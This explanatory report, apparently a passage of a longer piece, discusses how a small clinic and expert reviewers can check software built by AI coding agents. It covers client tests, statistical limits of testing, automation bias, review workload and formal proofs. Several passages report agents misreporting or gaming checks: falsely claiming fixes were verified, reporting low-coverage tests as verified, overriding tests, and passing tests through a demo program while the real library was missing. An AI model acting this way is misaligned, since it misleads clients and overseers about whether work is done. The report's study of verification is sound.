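The pair found that the calendar control rejected birth dates that were too early, but users could still type in impossible dates, even future ones. The headings in a financial table were one column to the left of the data. The application offered backups in Microsoft Access format but produced only a different kind of file. The pair sent the agent a list of faults, and it replied that everything was "fully implemented, verified and successfully compiled". When they tested again, the application still accepted impossible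 birth dates, and Microsoft Access could not open the new backup files.

The work took Mancas and Mancas more than 56 hours, compared with 3 hours and 19 minutes for the agent. They call the final version bug-free, but that covers only what they tested, and they don't report trying to open pupils' records from an account that should not have access to them.

The clinic's owner could similarly start with cases whose right answer they already know. They might book the last slot of the day, cancel it, move an appointment to a day when the clinic is closed, and register two patients with the same name. Before trying each case, they should write down what ought to happen, without relying on the agent for the answer. As the birth dates show, it also helps to enter the same information in every way the screen allows.

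Next, the owner can try things the system should forbid, using accounts for two invented patients, A and B, and one for a receptionist.

1. Log in as patient A, open a visit note and copy its web address.
2. Log in as patient B in another browser and paste the address.
3. Log out and paste it again.
4. As patient B, look for A's details through the search box, every list and any export.
5. As the receptionist, try to open, change and delete the note, if the receptionist should not have access to it.

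These steps cover several of the routes that Sion and April list for a rule of this kind. They would catch a fault that lets someone open another patient's file by changing the web address, but not a missing database rule, which shows only when someone alters a request. Any successful attempt shows the owner that the system is unsafe, but it may still be unsafe if they all fail.

A client can also check the work against existing records. If the clinic has moved its old calendar into the new system, the owner can compare the number of patients and the number of appointments in each week across the two, then pick some patients at random and compare their details line by line. This finds records that the agent lost or put in the wrong place. It doesn't help with anything the old calendar never covered, such as who may read a file.

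The owner can also ask the agent what it assumed. In the second Microsoft study, participants liked seeing a list of assumptions, and two participants used it to find errors. Questions about events at the clinic are better than questions about technical choices. For example, the owner could ask what happens to a patient's notes if the owner deletes the clinician who wrote them from the system.

The school-trip database had a fault of this kind. The agent had set it up so that deleting a county would also delete its schools, classes and trips, with possibly hundreds of rows in seven other tables. Nobody had asked for this, and the agent did not mention it in the first two versions. The computer scientist found it in the exported database code. The teacher could have found it by deleting a county in a test copy, but only if they had thought to try.

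The agent's answer to such a question may be wrong, so the owner should use invented data to test whatever it describes. The agent also cannot list a protection it never considered. An expert is more likely to know which protections are usually missing.

### Who can check what

The table sorts some properties of the booking system by who can readily check them.

| Property | Who can readily check it | How, and how far |
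|---|---|---|
| A booking appears at the right time in the calendar | Client | Cases with known answers |
| All old appointments are in the new system | Client | Counts and a random sample |
| A backup can bring the data back | Client | Restore it in a test copy |
| The rules suit the way the clinic works | Client | Once someone has raised the question |
| A copied link does not open another patient's note | Client | Only for the links they try |
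| Every route to the notes obeys the access rules | Expert | Read the rules and send altered requests |
| The system stores passwords and secret keys safely | Expert | Inspect the code and settings |
| The system keeps the records that the law requires | Expert | May need a lawyer as well as a programmer |
| No stranger has already read the notes | Expert, if complete logs exist; otherwise nobody | Examine the logs |
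| No exploitable fault remains anywhere | Nobody | A review can find faults but rarely show that none are left |
| Future changes will not break the access rules | Nobody | Someone has to check again after each change |

Some of the checks in the client's rows are incomplete, and an expert could take them further. The expert would still need the owner to say who should be allowed to read what.

### What a run of passed tests shows

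Suppose the owner tests 60 bookings and all of them work. How often might the system still fail?

If the system gets a share *f* of ordinary bookings wrong, the chance that *n* bookings drawn independently at random all work is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A programming textbook, *Is Parallel Programming Hard, And, If So, What Can You Do* (2017), applies this formula to a fault that appears in 10% of runs. Five runs will all pass 59% of the time even with the fault present, so five clean runs are weak evidence that it is gone.

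For a 95% upper bound, we look for the failure rate at which a clean run of *n* cases would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so *f* is about 3/*n*.

| Random cases, with no failure | 3/*n* | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
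| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

After 60 clean cases, the owner can be fairly confident that the system gets no more than 5% of ordinary bookings wrong. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such tests would find no failures. After 300 clean cases, that limit falls to 1%. At 40 bookings a day, a 1% failure rate would still mean about two faulty bookings in a five-day week.

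The rule only works if the owner can recognise a wrong result and draws the cases at random from the kind of bookings the clinic gets, for example from last year's appointment book. The owner will probably find more faults per hour by picking awkward cases by hand, but the rule doesn't apply to those cases, so it makes sense to do both.

If a test fails and the agent repairs the fault, the count starts again, because the repair may have broken something else. The Romanian pair retested their whole application after the last repairs, which took more than 20 of their 56 hours.

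The bound also says nothing about an attacker. The failure rate *f* is an average over ordinary use:

*f* = the sum of *p*(*x*) over every input *x* that the system handles wrongly,

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that an ordinary user's next input is *x*. Suppose the system has one fault: a certain altered request returns every visit note. Ordinary patients never send that request, so its *p*(*x*) is zero and so is *f*. The owner could test 300 or 300,000 random bookings without a failure. An attacker doesn't draw requests at random. They look for the one that works and send it, and for them the system fails every time. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, Kimi-K3's archive component likewise passed all its functional tests and then failed against all four attacks.

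Security testers can run a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs, to estimate the chance that an attacker will find a weakness they missed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimate holds only if the attacker has no more resources than the testers and uses a fuzzer that is no more efficient. An owner who has tried a few copied links has far fewer resources than most attackers, so the owner cannot get even this limited assurance.

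## How much does expert review catch, and what does it need?

Suppose the clinic's owner hires an outside programmer to review the booking system. The programmer can read the database rules and send altered requests, so they could find a missing rule that exposes every visit note. But experts miss faults, and miss many more after a machine has given them a wrong answer.

### What a useful review requires

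*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and sets out four requirements for the person doing it. The person needs causal power, meaning that their actions can make a real difference to the system or its effects, and epistemic access, meaning that they know enough to recognise a risk and what would reduce it. They also need self-control, which includes being able to stay attentive, and fitting intentions, because someone who would rather not find problems probably won't find them.

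The four conditions are based on argument, and the paper doesn't measure how many errors people catch when all four are met. They are still useful for identifying a review that could not have worked. For someone who examines finished work, they lead to roughly five practical requirements.

| Requirement | What happens at the clinic without it | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The programmer reads a faulty access rule and sees nothing wrong | They miss faults that someone planted as a test |
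| Access to the work | They see the screens and the agent's report but never the live database rules | They cannot say which version they reviewed |
| Time | They skim the rules because the site opens tomorrow | The review took far less time than careful reading would |
| Authority to reject | They report the fault and the site opens anyway | No review has ever delayed a launch |
| Independence | They lose money if the launch slips, or they adopt the agent's view of the system | The provider pays them, or they read the agent's report first |

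Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition. They see it as a means to the other conditions, because a competent person is more likely to understand the situation and act well in it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) is stricter and requires a reviewer to be able to do the task without AI and to show this regularly by finding planted faults. The owner cannot judge the programmer's skill any better than they can judge the agent's code, so they cannot tell a careful review that finds nothing from a careless one.

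Access is often incomplete even when the code is public. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Of these, 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. A reviewer with only the code can judge the method but cannot confirm that it produced the reported result. The clinic's programmer has a similar problem if they get the code but cannot see the live database's settings.

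Authority seems to affect how people see their role as well as what they can do. In the drone-crash experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and felt they had less to do with the crash. People may also leave formal authority unused. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report whenever they overrule a system may let doubtful output pass.

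A reviewer's independence depends on how they form their judgment as well as on who pays them. People who see a machine's conclusion first tend to notice the evidence that fits it, so one remedy is for reviewers to form their own view beforehand. For example, the programmer could agree with the owner on a list of who should be able to read what, and check the access rules against it, before opening the agent's readiness report.

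### How developers oversee coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 16 used agents several times a week. Twelve worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, partly because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss their work.

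They did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. They gave it standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, agreed a plan with it, and split the work into small pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because small tasks finished quickly, and did most of their checking afterwards.

Developers found it harder to review the agent's code than their own. One spent quite a while trying to understand the code just to change a font size. After each correction, they also had to review the code again in case the agent had changed something else. They used four shortcuts to cope.

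Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable record of what it had done. At the clinic, a plan could include a rule that patients see only their own notes, even though the agent never wrote that rule into the code. Others relied on passing tests instead of reading the code. One developer argued that people could stop looking at the code if they made sure the tests covered everything the customer wanted, which is very hard to do. Many skimmed summaries, lists of functions or diagrams that the agent had produced.

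The fourth shortcut was trusting the agent in areas the developer didn't know. One participant had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." That developer had access to the code and took the time to read it, but probably lacked the competence to judge it. Another participant gave two agents the same task and felt safer when the results agreed, though both agents could have made the same mistake.

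But one participant read and approved every line, because colleagues' decisions would depend on knowing exactly how the code behaved. Others reviewed carefully when an agent changed an established product but let it run freely on prototypes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They did not count the faults that reviewers missed, so the interviews cannot show how much harm the shortcuts did. The participants were heavy users at well-funded firms and mostly delegated small tasks. The clinic's programmer would receive a whole application at once, without having helped plan it, and would probably be more tempted to take shortcuts.

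### What a wrong suggestion does to experts

Medicine offers better measurements, because researchers can choose cases whose right answer they know. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

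| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. The size of the drop calls for some caution because every radiologist saw a suggestion for every image, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly on their own. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

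A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare the same people with and without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans both ways. Where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that expertise protects people completely, but it suggests that the mammography experiment may overstate the danger for the best reviewers.

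For software review, how reviewers handle problems that the AI fails to mark may matter more. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they detected) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's marks. Similarly, a programmer who starts from an agent's list of possible problems may look less hard for problems that aren't on it, such as a missing access rule.

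Doctors who have learned about AI's weaknesses can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored lower for diagnostic reasoning than the other half. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether training reduces the effect, only that it did not remove it.

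People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. A second human reviewer who reads the first one's conclusions before checking the work may therefore add less than the owner expects.

Experts can still do better with AI overall. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, also in Sánchez's review, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and the reading workload fell by 44%. This is compatible with the results of Dratsch and colleagues because the Swedish figures average over all cases, and the AI's help outweighed its mistakes. The Dratsch experiment isolates the cases where the AI was wrong, which are the ones a reviewer needs to catch.

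Sánchez suggests that AI support works best when people can check it easily. A radiologist can check a spot the AI has marked on an image by looking at it, but a doctor checking a full diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. This explanation is untested, although it fits a trial with 50 physicians in which access to GPT-4 barely changed their scores (76% with it, 74% without), even though the model alone scored 92%. An agent's statement that all access rules are in place is more like the diagnosis, because the programmer can confirm it only by finding every route to the data.

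Evidence also suggests that experts can catch errors in complex advice. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented statements in 6.5% of the AI's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the AI usually caught these statements, and the combination made fewer errors overall. Many of the invented statements were mild, such as an assumption about a patient's sex.

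These results come from doctors, and they don't give a catch rate for programmers who review an application built by an agent. A client who wants to know how much a particular review missed has to estimate it from that review.

### Estimating what the reviewers missed

Suppose two programmers, A and B, review the clinic's system separately. A finds 12 faults, B finds 10, and 6 faults are on both lists. Together they find 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults.

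If B's chance of finding a fault does not depend on whether A found it, B should find about the same share of A's faults as of all the faults in the system. B found 6 of A's 12, or half. B's 10 faults should then be about half of the total, *N*:

6/12 = 10/*N*, so *N* = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

The estimate is 20 faults, 4 of which have not been found. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two catches. With numbers this small, the result depends heavily on the overlap.

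| Faults on both lists | Faults found in total | Estimated number in the system | Estimated number unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| 5 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 7 | 15 | about 17 | about 2 |
| 8 | 14 | 15 | 1 |

The calculation underestimates how many faults remain when A and B tend to miss the same ones. Suppose the system has 30 faults. If A's and B's findings were independent, about four would overlap. But some faults, such as a login page that accepts any password, are easy for both to find, and others, such as a page whose response time reveals which usernames exist, are hard for both. Both find many of the easy ones, so the overlap rises to six. The formula then estimates 20 faults in total, with 4 unfound, when 14 are actually unfound.

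Faults of a kind that neither programmer can recognise do not affect the calculation, because they appear on neither list. Such blind spots are likely if A and B learned from the same courses, use the same checklist, or both start from the agent's report. It is therefore safer to treat the four unfound faults as a minimum.

If A reads mainly the database rules and B mainly the web pages, their lists will overlap little and the formula will instead overestimate the number of faults. Both reviewers have to examine the whole system, and someone has to decide when two differently worded findings describe the same fault.

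Planting faults gives a separate check on how much a reviewer catches. If another programmer hides ten faults in a test copy and reviewer A finds six, A probably catches around 60% of faults of that kind. But invented faults may be easier to find than the agent's own, and the test doesn't measure how well A finds kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

### Hours of review for a day of output

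Even a skilled reviewer with full access needs enough time. Tate and Yang give a rough idea of how much in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, based partly on a panel discussion with people from industry. They write that someone using AI can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and that an expert then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting it. The writer's share of the total work has fallen from about 80% to less than 20%, and the reviewer does the rest.

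Suppose a 50-page report takes 30 minutes to produce, and that this is 20% of the work. Review is the other 80%, or two hours, at 25 pages an hour. In an eight-hour day, one person could produce 16 such reports, or 800 pages. Reviewing them would take 32 hours, a full day's work for four experts. If each report took only 15 minutes to produce and reviewers still covered 25 pages an hour, it would take eight experts.

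An agent that needs no prompting could also run all night. At one report every half hour, it would produce 2,400 pages in 24 hours, and reviewing them would take 12 people.

The 80/20 split is practitioners' impression, and the review time includes rewriting. Code may well take longer to review than prose. In the Romanian school-trip project, people worked about 17 hours for every hour the agent worked, although those hours covered much more than reading.

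Given figures like these, nobody will carefully read everything that agents produce. Tate and Yang report that overloaded reviewers sometimes "let it go". A small clinic is better off than a company that constantly receives reports, because it needs only one system reviewed and the rules that protect its patient records are probably a small part of the code. The clinic still has to find and pay someone who can review them.

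### Why expert checking may become scarcer

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model with two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on people's time and on how long a decision's consequences take to appear. The amount of work agents can do therefore grows faster than the amount people can afford to check.

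In the model, some tasks are cheap to automate and affordable to check. The clinic's calendar is one example, since the receptionist can see whether a booking appears. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check fall in what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone". For a small clinic, access to the visit notes may well belong there.

A sensible owner might still use the system without a review, as an invented example shows. Suppose the booking system is worth $5,000 to the clinic. A freelancer would charge $8,000, so without an agent the clinic would not build it. An agent builds it for $200, and an expert review costs another $3,000. The clinic gains $4,800 without the review and $1,800 with it, so the review is worth buying only if it saves the clinic more than $3,000 in expected losses. Harm to patients counts towards those losses only to the extent that the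 clinic has to pay for it or chooses to care about it. Catalini and colleagues conclude that deploying unchecked work becomes privately rational while much of the risk falls on others.

The model also predicts that the supply of experts will shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so a firm that automates junior jobs also stops training its future reviewers. The paper calls this the "Missing Junior Loop". Senior experts add to the problem when they turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them.

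These conclusions are theoretical and follow from the model's assumptions about costs and skills. Better tools for checking would narrow the gap. But Tate and Yang heard something similar from organisations they spoke with, where expert reviewers were overloaded while junior colleagues were losing their jobs or not getting hired. They add that if the experts resign, their replacements may be less experienced and more willing to trust the AI's output. Accounts from a few organisations cannot show how common this is.

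### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it needs?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that existing experts may also get worse at checking, or, as they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. When a machine does the routine work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on. The operator still has to step in when something unusual happens, which is when they most need the skill and understanding they have lost.

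Mitchell and colleagues also warn that training could make human review of AI agents less careful. Tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of good work and train on them, agents may learn to produce more such summaries, making careful review even less likely. They present this as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

Much of their evidence concerns technology other than agents. For declining skill and attention, they cite 1995 research on operators of automated systems, a study of people writing essays with a chatbot, and a study of doctors who used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Their evidence about people overseeing agents is largely interviews and self-reports, including the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues. These accounts support the claim that people stop reading closely and find agents' code hard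 to understand, but they do not compare anyone's skill before and after a period of overseeing agents.

The colonoscopy study comes closest to measuring a loss of skill. It followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. Sánchez points out that the study had no randomised comparison, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some of the fall, and that nobody knows whether the fall lasted.

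Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The reply is fairly convincing about attention but less so about skill. A programmer who reviews agents' code all day writes less code but gets plenty of practice at reading it, if they actually read it. It is an open question whether that practice is enough to keep them good at finding faults.

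Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, record their own judgment before seeing the agent's, and rotate between tasks. They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge performance.

### When a better checker leaves weaker experts

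*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows how an organisation could lose its skill at checking work without anyone being careless. In the paper's model, people and an automated checker both look for errors, and the organisation decides how much to spend on keeping its people in practice.

Suppose a checker alone catches 60% of errors. A skilled person can then add up to 40 percentage points. If the checker catches 98%, the same person can add at most two, so practice seems less worth paying for. In the notation of the model, *m* is the chance of missing an error while the checker works, *K* is human skill and *G* is the checker's precision. The condition is

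∂²*m* / ∂*K* ∂*G* > 0,

which means that extra skill reduces missed errors by less when the checker is better. In the model this holds at every level of precision as long as people accept a false-alarm rate above about 2.3%. With a stricter limit, skill and a better checker can sometimes reinforce each other.

Gan and Gan illustrate the result with an organisation that chooses the cheapest balance between practice and errors.

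| Errors detected | With the least informative checker | With the most informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| While the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| When the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation stops paying for routine practice. It does better on ordinary days and has lower expected costs overall, but its detection rate is only 21.5% when the checker first fails. Accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% raises that detection rate to 50.6%. Retraining begins after the failure, and within ten periods the gap between the two organisations shrinks to six points.

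These percentages come from a hypothetical example. Gan and Gan say that the evidence from colonoscopy and aviation fits the pattern but doesn't isolate the cause. In one aviation study they cite, of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well a pilot flew an approach by hand.

We can also see from the model why promising to retrain people later is not enough. Suppose an organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and must wait four periods for new training to take effect. Its skill shrinks three times before the training helps, to 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting level, so it must start with a skill level of 1/0.729, or about 1.37.

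Some regulators require regular practice. In the United States, licensed nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status. In Gan and Gan's example, keeping enough skill to detect at least half of the errors during any failure adds about 15% to an organisation's costs if it has the most informative checker. It adds nothing with either of the two less informative checkers, because the organisation is already paying for the practice.

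## Can tests, proofs or another AI replace the human reviewer?

Experts don't have time to read everything that agents produce, so something else has to do part of the checking. The main candidates are automated tests, formal proofs and other AI systems. Ding and colleagues rank the kinds of evidence behind research agents' claims in eight tiers. Formal proof checkers are in the top tier, and tests that run the code come just below. Human judgment is near the bottom, in the same band as a model's own opinion.

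A check in a high tier gives a more conclusive answer, but somebody still has to decide what to check. For the clinic's booking system, that decision is a large part of the work.

### Unit tests, mutation testing and static analysis

Suppose the agent put the clinic's rule for visit notes into one small function in the programming language Python:

```
def may_read(user, note):
    if user.role == "clinician":
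        return True
    return user.id == note.patient_id
```

The function returns yes for any clinician, and for anyone else only if their ID matches the patient ID on the note.

A unit test runs a piece of code like this with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose the agent wrote two tests, one checking that patient 217 can open their own note and the other that a clinician can open it. Both pass, and together they run every line, so a tool that measures coverage (the share of the code that the tests run) reports 100%. But neither test checks that patients cannot read each other's notes.

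Mutation testing can expose this gap. A program makes copies of the code, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. If the tests still pass on a mutant, they would not have detected that mistake in the original.

| Version of the function | Patient 217 opens own note (expected: yes) | Clinician opens it (expected: yes) | Patient 218 opens it (expected: no) |
|---|---|---|---|
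| Original | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Last line always answers yes | Passes | Passes | **Fails** |
| Last line always answers no | **Fails** | Passes | Passes |
| Last line answers yes if the IDs differ | **Fails** | Passes | **Fails** |

With only the agent's two tests, the mutant that lets everyone read everything survives, and the mutation score is two out of three. The third test catches that mutant.

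Static analysis examines code without running it. A type checker, for example, can warn that the function will crash when a visitor has no account and `user` is empty. A programmer could also write a custom rule that flags every place where the program fetches a note without first calling `may_read`. Mutation testing can miss these places because it alters only existing code. `may_read` could have a perfect score even if the export page never calls it. But someone has to think of the custom rule, and no static analysis tool can determine whether every clinician should see every patient's notes.

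### When the agent writes both the code and the tests

Developers rarely write tests before they ask an AI for code, so the AI usually supplies the tests along with the code. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the user then has to check whether the tests capture what they wanted. In their view, this shifts the user's mental work rather than reducing it.

*TDD-Agent* (2026) shows how code and tests can go wrong together. Its agent generates tests, runs its code against them and revises whichever seems to be at fault. In less than 10% of the failures, the agent broke correct code to satisfy a wrong test or discarded a valid test that its code failed. In most failures, the finished code passed all the agent's own tests but failed the project's tests, which the researchers had withheld from the agent. Repeated testing and repair misses any fault that the generated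 tests don't exercise.

The agent may also test too little and report success anyway. In an example from *SCATE* (2026), Gemini CLI had to write tests for part of an open-source Java library. It stopped after reporting that the tests were "generated and verified", but they covered 31% of the branches (the different ways the code can go at each decision). *SCATE* finds that agents tend to test simple functions and straight-line code even when told to maximise coverage. A client could ask for the coverage figure, which a tool measures without relying on the agent's account. A low figure is a clear warning, but a high one proves little, as `may_read` shows.

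Some tests also replace real components with stand-ins called mocks, such as a pretend database that always returns the expected answer. Mocks make tests fast and easy to write, but a test with a pretend database cannot show that the real one lacks its access rules. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents were more likely than other contributors to change tests and to add mocks. The paper suggests telling agents in their standing instructions when to use mocks. A programmer could easily do this, but the clinic's owner probably would not think of it.

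Giving the agent somebody else's tests creates a different problem, because the agent can pass them without building what was requested. *Building to the Test* (2026) asked agents to build a software library, a reusable component that other programs call. Agents that could not see the tests built less of the library than requested. Agents that could run the tests passed them by writing the expected behavior into a throwaway demonstration program, while the library was missing or unused. At the clinic, the equivalent would be a demonstration page that shows the right appointments while the real booking code does nothing. One way to catch this is to disable the component that is supposed to do the work and rerun the tests, which should then fail.

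It is hard to say how common these problems are in everyday use. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) notes that the usual benchmarks check whether agents' code passes existing tests, not whether agents adequately test the code they add. It cites earlier work in which nearly a third of agents' accepted changes later needed bug fixes or restructuring. Restructuring doesn't always indicate a fault, so the share with faults may be well below a third.

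### Programmers who stopped reading the code

Some experienced programmers now rely almost entirely on automated checks. *Fragments* (April 2026), a column on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, quotes a developer who says "verified" used to mean "read by you". The developer says agents now produce so much that the word also has to cover work checked by tests, type checkers and other automated checks.

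Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many developers to write readable code, went further. On 23 July 2026 he posted on X that his strategy was "to not read any of the code written by my agents", because only then could he benefit from their speed. Instead, he put constraints on the agents, including unit tests, mutation testing, coverage targets, quality measures and Gherkin tests, which are acceptance tests in structured plain English. He had very high confidence in code that met all of these constraints.

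Mark Seemann, a programmer who writes about how developers can know that software works, addressed this question in October in *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026). His first thought was to ask how anyone could know that unread code was correct, but he dismissed this as a knee-jerk reaction. He argues that programmers misread their own code and that even careful reviews miss defects. Writing tests first doesn't solve the problem either, because the most common mistake is to leave out a test. He concludes that an AI-driven process only has to do better than people. He sees no inherent barrier to that, but does not claim that it has happened yet.

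This was a change from January, when he argued in his ploeh blog post *AI-generated tests as ceremony* (2026) that letting a model write the tests missed the point. He held that a test should work like a scientific experiment, making a prediction that could turn out false, and that tests a model adds routinely are only ceremony. By February, in *critiquing tests* (2026) on the same blog, he was asking what standards such tests should meet. He reasoned that because they take little effort to produce, high coverage is the least anyone should demand.

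Martin also changed his mind, though he did not go back to reading code. In August he wrote that he barely looked at it, but that controlling the agents was hard work and took all his engineering skill. Goldsmith's *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (2026) describes Martin's routine at that point, in which agents diagnosed problems in the running application, fixed them, audited the fixes and repaired whatever the audit found. A few weeks later Martin decided that he hardly needed his constraints, which he called his harness. Fowler's *Fragments* of 16 September 2026 quotes him as saying that the agents had improved so much that the need for it "was obviated", and that perhaps no more than the loosest harness was still needed.

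Fowler complains that Martin's posts give little detail, and they include no count of the defects that reached users. They show only that one very experienced programmer feels safe. Seemann is right that people miss defects too, but this supports Martin's practice only if someone measures both ways of working on the same kind of software.

The exchange is also about people who could read the code if they had to. Martin knew which constraints to impose and would presumably recognise a strange result. The clinic's owner would find it much harder to choose tests as Martin did than to skip reading the code.

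*I No Longer Read My Agents' Code* (Bouchery, 2026) describes a similar practice and is more explicit about what it depends on. Before writing any code, Bouchery's agent derives test cases in ordinary language from a detailed specification. It then turns them into a script that queries the application without involving a language model. The model therefore can't invent a passing result, although, as he says, the result is only as good as the test. Because the test cases are in ordinary language, an owner could read them and correct some. The edge cases would still come from the agent, and Bouchery pushes his agent hard to find more. He also keeps the code readable in case somebody needs to read it.

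### How a small program checks a proof

A formal proof can cover every possible case, while tests cover only the cases somebody chose. Someone states the property to be proved in a logical language precise enough for a computer to process. A person or an AI then writes the proof as a series of steps, and a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. The checker's core, called the kernel, is a fairly small program that specialists can inspect. Anyone who trusts the kernel doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof or follow the argument.

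For the clinic's function, the property could be that, for every user *u* and note *n*, may_read(*u*, *n*) is false if *u* has the role "patient" and the ID of *u* differs from the patient ID on *n*. The proof takes three steps.

1. The role of *u* is "patient", so the condition about clinicians fails and the function goes on to its last line.
2. The last line answers yes only if the two IDs are equal.
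3. By assumption they differ, so the answer is no.

This argument covers every patient and note the clinic will ever have, whereas the third unit test covered only one of each. If the agent's last line of code always answered yes, step 2 would be false and the checker would reject the proof, however confident the agent's report was.

That is why Ding and colleagues put proof checkers at the top, in contrast to systems in which a model assesses its own results. The developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023, reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own results.

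### "No patient can read another patient's record"

A proof about one function does not protect the clinic if some page never calls it. The owner needs a rule about the whole system, which might look like this. For every state *s* that the system can reach, every patient *p*, every request *q* and every record *r*:

owner(*r*) ≠ *p* ⟹ *r* ∉ reply(*s*, *p*, *q*)

In words, the reply to a patient's request never contains someone else's record. This covers every request, including altered ones that only an attacker would send. If the agent proved this about the real system, no patient could open another's file by changing a number in the web address.

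The rule is still narrower than its English version sounds.

| What happens | Does the rule forbid it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger without an account reads a note | No | *p* stands only for patients |
| The receptionist reads a note | No | *p* stands only for patients |
| A patient deletes someone else's note | No | The rule covers only what the system sends back |
| The search box reveals that a neighbor is a patient | Only if a name counts as part of the record | The rule depends on the definition of "record" |
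| Someone logs in with a stolen password | No | The system takes them for the patient |
| A parent opens a young child's record | Yes, though the clinic may want to allow it | The child owns the record |
| The system refuses every request | No | An empty reply contains no record |

The definition of "reply" matters as much. If the browser talks directly to the database, as in many Lovable applications, a proof about the clinic's own server code would not cover what the database sends, so anyone could read the notes even if the proof is correct. Exports, reminder emails and backups raise the same problem.

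A stricter rule would deal with the search box. Take two states *s* and *s*′ that differ only in other patients' data. Patient *p* should get the same reply in both:

reply(*s*, *p*, *q*) = reply(*s*′, *p*, *q*)

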